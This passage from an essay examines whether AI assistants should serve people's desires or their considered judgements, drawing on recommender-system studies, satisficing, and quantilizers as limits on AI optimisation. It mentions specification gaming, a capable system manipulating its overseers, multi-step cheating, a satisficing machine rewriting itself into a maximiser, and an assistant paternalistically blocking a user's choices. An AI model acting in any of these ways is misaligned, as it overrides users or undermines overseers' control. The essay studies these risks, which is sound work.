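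This works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean. Brains and the internal states of language models have no such labels. If a researcher found a pattern of brain activity that appeared whenever the scholar thought about wine, the researcher would still have to establish whether it represented his own judgement that wine is good, his memory of enjoying it, or his knowledge that other people praise it.

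## Should an AI serve what people want or what they judge good?

Even an AI that knew both what someone judged good and what she wanted would need a rule for when the two conflict. Suppose Clara thinks learning Portuguese would be a great good, because she could talk to her husband's family in Lisbon and read novels she now knows only in translation. But she never feels like studying. She paid for a course a year ago, has opened it twice, and spends most evenings watching cookery videos. She also has an AI assistant that suggests what to do with her free time.

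### What an AI could aim at

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses six things that an AI could serve. They would give Clara quite different evenings.

| The AI serves | What it goes by | What Clara's assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally asks for | Plays a cookery video when she asks for one |
| Intentions | What she means by asking | Picks a video she hasn't already seen |
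| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Queues up more videos and stops mentioning the course |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and well informed | Suggests Portuguese only if knowing more would make her want it |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Suggests Portuguese, or perhaps an early night |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her own or society's beliefs | Probably leaves the choice to her |

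Gabriel does not list stated preferences separately, and these depend on the question asked. Clara will say videos if the assistant asks what she feels like doing, but Portuguese if it asks what she would ideally do.

Revealed preferences give the least weight to a good that someone recognises but doesn't desire, because such a good hardly affects behaviour. Gabriel also objects that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or steep discounting of the future, and that people who have had hard lives may learn to want very little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a person can click on a link without benefiting from it.

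An AI that served Clara's interests would treat her judgement only as evidence of what is good for her. If she would be better off sleeping, it should tell her so, no matter how highly she values studying Portuguese.

Gabriel favours values, by which he means moral principles. These can include limits on harming others and some freedom for people to direct the AI themselves. Clara harms nobody by watching videos, so moral principles may offer little guidance about her evening. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) instead defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that aren't merely a means to something else. Clara used such a criterion when she bought the course, but she has hardly used it since. On this definition, a good that someone admires but never acts on may not be one of their values.

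### Would Clara want to study if she thought about it?

Informed preferences are useful when a desire depends on a mistake. Someone who smokes because he thinks it's harmless might stop wanting to if he knew the facts. But Clara isn't mistaken about Portuguese, and she might still prefer the videos if she were better informed. Gabriel cites Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and good at finding means to her ends, whatever her ends are.

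The result depends largely on what the imagined reflection includes. If it only adds facts, her desires may not change. If it includes the repeated contemplation that Locke recommended, continued until she acquires a relish for studying, she will certainly want to study, but only because the designers specified that reflection should continue until she did.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version of this idea called *coherent extrapolated volition*. A very powerful AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

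The condition about the people we wish we were could help Clara. If she wishes she were someone who studied in the evenings, her extrapolated self may study, even if no new fact would make the actual Clara want to. Locke's scholar does not wish to become a wine lover, so his extrapolated self could still ignore wine.

But Yudkowsky meant the proposal for humanity as a whole, and people have no shared view about how Clara should spend her evenings. They might agree only on something general, such as helping each person become who they want to be. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think it is far from clear how anyone could put such abstract principles into practice. It is also unclear why Clara should defer to an imagined version of herself who may be very different from her.

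### A good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aligning AI with preferences of any kind. They point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. Clara is disposed to choose the videos and likes them more, but she may judge Portuguese to be better. Telling an AI to satisfy her preferences therefore doesn't tell it what to do.

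Preferences also change, sometimes because people work at changing them. Someone may practise an art form to appreciate it better, and Clara might come to enjoy Portuguese in the same way. An AI that serves only her current preferences has no reason to help her change them. It might even steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is acceptable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected should agree on. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone values, and accepts that some choices have no best answer. It also recognises that a person's values can matter more than her latest request, and lets those values change without manipulating them.

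Such an assistant might ask Clara whether she still hopes to learn Portuguese, and suggest ten minutes of it before the first video. If she said no, it would play the video. This is sensible, but the norms don't specify how often it should ask again, or whether it should stop suggesting videos unless she asks.

Developers already do something similar when they train language models on human ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than say what they themselves want.

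### How serving behaviour can go wrong

Recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites, mostly serve revealed preferences. They predict which items a user will click on, share or keep watching, and show those.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The platform in their model makes this mistake even though it is sincerely trying to make its users happy.

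The model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side. An item is worth *v* on average to the considered side, for as long as that side is still interested. After each item, the probability that it is still interested is *q*. Each item also uses up time worth *W*. Finally, there is a probability *p* after each item that impulse carries the user on to the next one, whatever the considered side wants. The expected value of a session to the considered side, S, and the expected number of items, T, are then

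S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those watched after the user's considered side no longer wanted more. Suppose v is 2, W is 1, and the platform makes one of two changes.

| | q | p | Items watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
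| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Content that is harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of the session, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero value. If the platform raised p any further, the user would expect to lose by visiting and would stay away.

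A little temptation can still be good for people if it also improves the content. If v rises by 0.8 times p, the session's value to the user peaks at 6, when p is 0.5. Clara might benefit from a language app that was slightly hard to put down. But the setting that kept her on the app longest, for about 14 items, would again be worth nothing to her.

These results depend on treating the considered side's preferences as what the user really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues say they adopt this view, so the model can't be used to defend it. In their model, the considered side also decides whether to begin a session, so Clara would open her course whenever she thought it worth her time. The model explains why people watch more than they think they should, but not why they never start something they think worthwhile.

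### What happens when platforms ask

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

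Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those they would have seen without it. The algorithm also selected tweets with more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

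Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. Also, a user who says she wants more tweets of a certain kind may be reporting a desire, not a judgement that they are good for her.

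Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, came closer to comparing desires with judgements. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommender on each set of answers and tested both on 6,488 other people. For 2,504 of these participants, the two would have recommended different articles, such as a story about a celebrity paternity scandal and tips on personal finance.

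| | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

Each recommender did better on the questions closest to its own target, so the results don't show which one served people better. However, people who received the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19% more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again. These answers are harder to dismiss, although nobody had to pay.

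The participants all read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. In ordinary life, many people would scroll past the finance tips, as Clara ignores her course. Serving people's ideal preferences may require finding something they both approve of and will open.

More recent systems let people say what they value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o score tweets for how strongly they expressed each of 19 values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. Users could give each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the program ranked their feeds by the weighted total. The new order was almost unrelated to Twitter's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. In an earlier test with 141 people, each feed promoted one value that the user rated highly. Participants could tell it from Twitter's version 76.1% of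 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study didn't test whether the feeds made people's lives better. Someone who values learning could turn that weight up and spend her evenings reading about other people's studies instead of studying herself.

*Dear Algo* (2026) studies a system that applies users' explicit requests to their feeds. Its evidence is observational, and it leaves a randomised test to future work.

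Adding a helpful message can also backfire if the platform still learns from behaviour. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., showed a randomly chosen group of users clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed that some users liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated, so it began to show them more of these videos. The researchers didn't ask whether these users thought they ought to be asleep. But if Clara's assistant learned from everything she clicked, a video about Lisbon meant to encourage her Portuguese might lead it to show her more travel videos without getting her to study more.

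### The case for serving desires anyway

An AI that serves desires will tend to neglect distant goods. Clara's conversations in Lisbon are years away, and tonight she will skip her lesson if a video attracts her more. As the assistant gets better at choosing videos, she becomes even less likely to do the lesson.

Someone who thinks an AI should serve people's desires can reply that Clara really does enjoy the videos. Her behaviour is also harder to fake than her opinions, since she gives up an evening each time she watches but can praise Portuguese without giving up anything. And an AI need not treat every click equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions people thought about for longer, so Clara's payment for the course would count for more than a tap on the screen when she is tired.

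This is a good way to make revealed preferences less impulsive, but it would not have helped if Clara had admired the language just as much and never bought the course.

### Whose judgement, and who enforces it?

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. If the assistant blocked videos until Clara had finished studying her Portuguese verbs, she could reasonably resent it, even though she agrees that studying is the better use of an evening.

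Khambatta and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that an algorithm can learn each person's own ideals, whereas an official who designs a policy to steer people's choices usually has to decide what is good for everyone. So the AI need not impose anyone else's values on Clara. But it would still be overruling what she wants tonight in favour of what she thinks in her better moments, and she is a competent adult in both cases. Whether the AI suggests or compels also matters, as does whether she asked for its help. If she told it in January to hold her to three lessons a week, blocking the videos is easier to defend, though she should presumably be able to cancel the arrangement.

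Her judgement may also be insincere or borrowed. She may praise Portuguese because her husband's family expects it, or because an AI persuaded her. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for cases where the AI might distort people's beliefs, make value judgements for them, or take over decisions that should express their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave conversations with moderate or severe risks more approval than average. Some sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

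Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning AI can disempower users by substituting its own judgements for theirs. If an AI first told Clara what was good and then served her judgement, it would be serving its own judgement. The researchers found no confirmed case of Claude distorting a user's value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user complained in the same conversation.

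Because people can take their judgments about what is good from others, the assistant has reason to ask Clara why she wants to learn, and to accept that she may change her mind. This isn't a reason to serve desires instead, since those can also come from advertisements and social media feeds.

Locke's scholar, who recognises that wine is a good but doesn't desire it, raises a different problem. An AI that served his judgements might fill his evenings with wine, although Locke would say that he is right to look for his happiness elsewhere. People recognise far more goods than they can pursue, so an AI that promoted all of them would be exhausting, even if every judgement was sincere and the person's own.

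Clara judges Portuguese a great good but doesn't study it, and there could therefore be two explanations. She may admire people who speak Portuguese as she admires people who play the cello, without having concluded that she should learn it herself. Or she may have decided that she ought to learn, and be sorry each month that she hasn't. An assistant has good reason to offer help in the second case, but in the first it has little reason to do more than mention a good course if she asks. It should serve what she has concluded she should pursue, rather than everything she judges good, and her current wishes should limit how hard it pushes.

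### Recording reasons as well as scores

A single score for Portuguese can't distinguish these two cases, or record why Clara values the language. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value many things because of other things they value. Someone who gets a flu vaccine usually does so to avoid flu, but a program that learns only a score for each outcome can't represent that connection. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome *o* as

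V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much *o* changes the expected value she gets from another outcome *x*.

Suppose Clara values speaking Portuguese at 10 for its own sake, and a close relationship with her husband's family is worth 80 more to her than a distant one. If she thinks speaking Portuguese would raise the chance of a close relationship from 30% to 80%, its impact is 40 (0.5 × 80) and its total value is 50. An AI assistant with this information could suggest a weekly call with a cousin who speaks English, which might give her much of what she hopes for without having to learn Portuguese. If the whole family learned English, the assistant could calculate that Portuguese was now worth only about 10 to her.

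But De Font-Reaulx lets readers replace "value" with "desire" or "preference", so his structure uses one number for both how much Clara values Portuguese and how much she wants it. He also leaves open whether an AI should help someone satisfy a desire that rests on a false belief.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a program that keeps a separate score for each value. It learns what each value means in a particular setting and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The method assumes that values are the main influence on behaviour, so if it inferred Clara's values from her evenings, it would probably give learning a weight near zero. Jahanbakhsh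 and colleagues avoid this problem by letting users set the weights themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision in three steps. A person evaluates her options by several standards, such as how enjoyable or how worthwhile they are. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides what to do. This account could distinguish the two versions of Clara. Both rate Portuguese highly in the first step, but only the one who has decided that she ought to learn it has ranked studying above another evening of videos.

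In this model, though, people roughly follow their rankings unless habit or a mistake gets in the way. The model has no separate measure of how strongly Clara feels drawn to study. An assistant would need one to tell whether she has got into the habit of watching videos or has no desire to study. A reminder might be enough to break a habit, but if she has no desire to study, she may need a course she would enjoy.

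## Is it a fault to leave a recognised greater good unpursued?

Locke thought that nearly everyone leaves great goods unpursued. Once people are free of pain, "a moderate portion of good" contents them (§44), and they would rather not risk a change (§59). If this life were the only one, Locke would see little wrong with that. People could choose different things "and yet all choose right", like bees that enjoy flowers and beetles that enjoy other food (§55). He approved of a doctor who told a patient with sore eyes that wine was good for him if he enjoyed drinking it more than seeing (§54).

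But the bees and beetles each pursue what they like best, whereas a contented person may pass up something he himself would enjoy more. Locke complains that people "waste so much" of their lives on trifles (§44), and he thinks they are badly mistaken if they are content to do without heaven. These remarks leave open whether contentment is irrational in itself, or only when the neglected good is as great as heaven.

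### Stopping at good enough

In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon described a sensible way of settling for less than the best, called *satisficing*, in which you search until you find an option that is good enough and then stop. Suppose a woman selling her house gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from £200,000 to £300,000, and each week of waiting costs her £2,000. If she has an offer of £280,000, there is a one-in-five chance that the next will be better, by an average of £10,000 when it is. Waiting another week is therefore worth £2,000 (0.2 × £10,000), which is exactly what it costs. She should take the first offer of £280,000 or more, although a better one would probably come eventually.

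A seller who can do this calculation is still maximising, with the cost of waiting included. Simon was more interested in people who can't do it, perhaps because they have no idea what offers to expect. They have to pick a standard and stick to it.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than an approximation to maximising that takes less effort, because reaching the standard changes how an agent behaves. Its model scores each option by multiplying the share of past occasions on which the agent chose it by how far its average result is above or below the standard. Suppose a man has spent 90% of his evenings out at an Italian restaurant, which he rates 7 out of 10, and the other 10% at a Thai restaurant, which he rates 5. If his standard is 6, the Italian scores 0.9 (0.9 × 1) and the Thai −0.1 (0.1 × −1), so he stays with the Italian. If his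 standard is 8, the Italian scores −0.9 and the Thai −0.3, so he tries the Thai again even though he likes it less. When the standard is too high, the model never settles on one option.

Some evidence suggests that people who insist on the best enjoy it less. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a study of job seekers in which maximisers got starting salaries about 20% higher than satisficers did, but were less satisfied with their jobs and more likely to fantasise about jobs they hadn't applied for. The study doesn't show that lowering one's standards makes one happier, since people who are already anxious may search harder.

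### Declining a better option at no cost

The house seller gives up a better price to avoid waiting. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote made the stronger claim that a person may reasonably turn down something better even when accepting it has no downside. In his example, someone at work in the middle of the afternoon has had a good lunch and knows he would enjoy a free snack from the fridge beside his desk. He isn't dieting or too busy, but he feels fine as he is and doesn't take one.

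If someone turns down a snack while judging that having it would be better all things considered, he is akratic by Davidson's definition. Slote thinks he is merely moderate.

Philip Pettit objected in 1984 that such a person has no reason for what he does. He would enjoy the snack, which is a reason to take it. "I'm fine as I am" is not a reason to leave it, because he would also be fine if he ate it. The fact that an option is good enough can be a reason to choose it over one that isn't, but not over one that is better.

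Slote's defenders could say that the man values moderation and doesn't want to be someone who eats whatever is within reach. But then leaving the snack may be better by his own standards, in which case he hasn't turned down a greater good.

A more promising reply draws on Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that justify an action and reasons that require it. The pleasure of a snack makes eating it sensible, but may not make leaving it foolish. If so, the man needs no special reason to leave it. This is plausible for small pleasures, but if the fridge held a pill that would give him ten more healthy years, "I'm fine as I am" would be a bizarre thing to say. Anyone who accepts the reply has to explain why a large benefit requires us to act and a small one doesn't.

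James Dreier argued in 2004 that satisficing makes sense in ethics but not in a person's private choices. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to famine relief knows that giving a fifth would do more good, but she has plans of her own for the money. A tenth can be morally enough because those plans give her a non-moral reason to stop there. The man beside the fridge has no such reason. Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing permits too much even in ethics, because it would allow someone to make things worse for no reason, as long as the result was still acceptable.

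Pettit's objection is strong against Slote's example, but it doesn't affect Locke's scholar, who never judges that an evening of wine would be better than an evening of study.

### Why build a machine that stops short?

A machine's designers may want it to leave some improvements alone because its idea of an improvement may be wrong, and greater intelligence won't necessarily correct a badly chosen goal. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries hard to increase it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the example of simulated creatures, evolved to move as fast as possible, that grew large legs and fell over.

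*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers need to limit how hard powerful AI systems optimise, because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much, and losing control of such a system would be irreversible. But not knowing how much is too much also makes the limit hard to set. Testing may not help much, since *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that some failures appear only when optimisation is strong. For example, a system can manipulate its overseers only if it is capable enough.

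### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a design called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a trusted set of actions, such as those a person might take, each with a probability. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. It can therefore identify the highest-scoring action and still usually choose another.

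Suppose the planner in the burning building has 1,000 equally likely plans, modelled on what firefighters do. One would accidentally set off the gas main, with a harm of 1,000, and the others would do no harm. Since the planner's goal is distance from the building, the plan that causes the explosion ranks first.

| How the planner chooses | Chance of the explosion | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all the plans | 0.1% | 1 |
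| At random from the best 10% | 1% | 10 |
| At random from the best 1% | 10% | 100 |
| Always the highest-ranked plan | 100% | 1,000 |

With *q* at 0.1, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted set. If D(a) is the original probability of action *a*, and P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then P(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does and summing over all actions shows that expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful or why. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee serves the goal better.

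The guarantee is only as good as the trusted set. If firefighters' plans were often disastrous, a limit of ten times their expected harm would still allow terrible harm. The limit also weakens when harm depends on a combination of choices. If the machine chooses separately each time from the best 10%, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 times as likely, and a harmful sequence of six can become a million times as likely.

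Good side effects cause a further problem, because ordinary actions may do a lot of harm but also enough good to cancel it out, and a quantilizer can multiply the harm without multiplying the good. Carey proves that if the effects missing from the machine's goal can be good or bad without limit, only copying the demonstrations exactly offers any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations. In one, the designers gave a one-legged robot the goal of leaning forward, although they wanted it to hop forward without falling. A program that maximised leaning made the robot fall over. Quantilizers learned from the best of 3,835 attempts by people controlling the robot, and the one that used the top 1%, about 38 attempts, did much better than a program that imitated all 3,835. In the other two simulations, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. They beat the maximisers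 in all three, but this may be mostly because they stayed close to what people did.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that making a system optimise less strongly would reduce its performance too much, because this limits good plans as well as bad ones. The report describes an alternative in which developers train a system only on short-term results and use people's approval to judge whether its actions are sensible. The system then gets no reward for elaborate schemes that produce results later. Experiments with language model agents showed that this could prevent multi-step cheating.

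### Would a satisficer stay one?

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that a machine designed to stop once it reaches a target might not be safe. His example is a machine whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. If it can rewrite itself, an easy way to reach the target may be to become a maximiser, since a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected total.

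A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which the machine has to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5 (½ × 8 + ½ × 9). As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to 9, so she can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

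The title of Armstrong's essay slightly overstates the case. A satisficer that already has an adequate plan has no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser, but it has no reason to avoid it either. This is where Pettit's objection matters in practice. If more paperclips are always better by the machine's own standards, its goal gives it no reason to stop at nine, and so no reason to keep the rule that makes it stop.

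Designers could instead make every paperclip after the ninth worthless to the machine, so Sally would gain nothing by holding out for ten. But this machine is still a maximiser with a ceiling, and Armstrong worries that it would obsessively count its paperclips to become ever more certain that it had nine.

A quantilizer is better protected against turning itself into a maximiser or building one. Such actions are presumably very rare in a trusted set of human actions, and MIRI points out that a quantilizer would be correspondingly unlikely to take them.

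### Aiming for a range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) designed an agent for which more is not always better. The user gives it an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable results, such as ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. Twelve oranges would be no better than ten, because they fall outside the set. Becoming a maximiser would therefore not help this agent the way it helped Sally.

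Before each step, the agent works out which totals it can still reach. Then it chooses an action, possibly at random, and sets a new aspiration for the rest of the task. If it has bought four oranges, for instance, it might aim for six more pieces of fruit. Dima and colleagues prove that if the original aspiration is achievable, the agent's expected totals will fall within it. Many actions usually meet this requirement, so the agent can use additional safety rules to choose among them.

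The guarantee covers only averages. An agent that tossed a coin and bought either no fruit or twenty pieces at €1 each would meet the aspiration on average but never buy ten. It could also steal ten oranges, which would also cost it less than €1 each. Much of the agent's safety therefore depends on the additional safety rules, including a rule against theft, which the aspiration doesn't supply.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models in a different way. Its method, SITAlign, chooses the most helpful answer it can find among those that are harmless enough. On one set of test questions, it beat an earlier method by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. But SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, so a mistake in how it measures helpfulness could do as much damage as before, unless the harmlessness score rules out the resulting answers.

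### When does the gap protect anyone?

An agent has more reason to pursue the option it ranks highest when its ranking is reliable. Suppose good trials have shown that the best of a medical program's 100 treatments cures 90% of patients, while the next nine each cure 60%. If the program picked at random from the best ten, it would cure only 63% on average (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 60). Failing to choose the best treatment would be a defect, and so is the drunkard's failure to stay sober, since he is right about what drink is doing to him.

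The scholar's indifference to wine is harmless, since he lets nobody down by reading. Even if Pettit is right about the man beside the fridge, the man has missed only a snack.

The gap can be a safeguard when a plan looks very good because someone has overlooked something. Suppose an accountant calculates that she could save the most lives by stealing £1 million from her employer and giving it to famine relief. If she has no desire to do it, her indifference protects her employer, and probably her too. Sackris's students can't use this defence for buying lattes instead of donating, because giving a few dollars to a well-run charity is ordinary and little can go wrong.

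A gap that nobody designed is much less dependable. Gemma 2 often worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed a familiar one. This weakness might occasionally stop a model from carrying out a bad plan, but it could also stop the model from acting on its judgement that a plan is dangerous.
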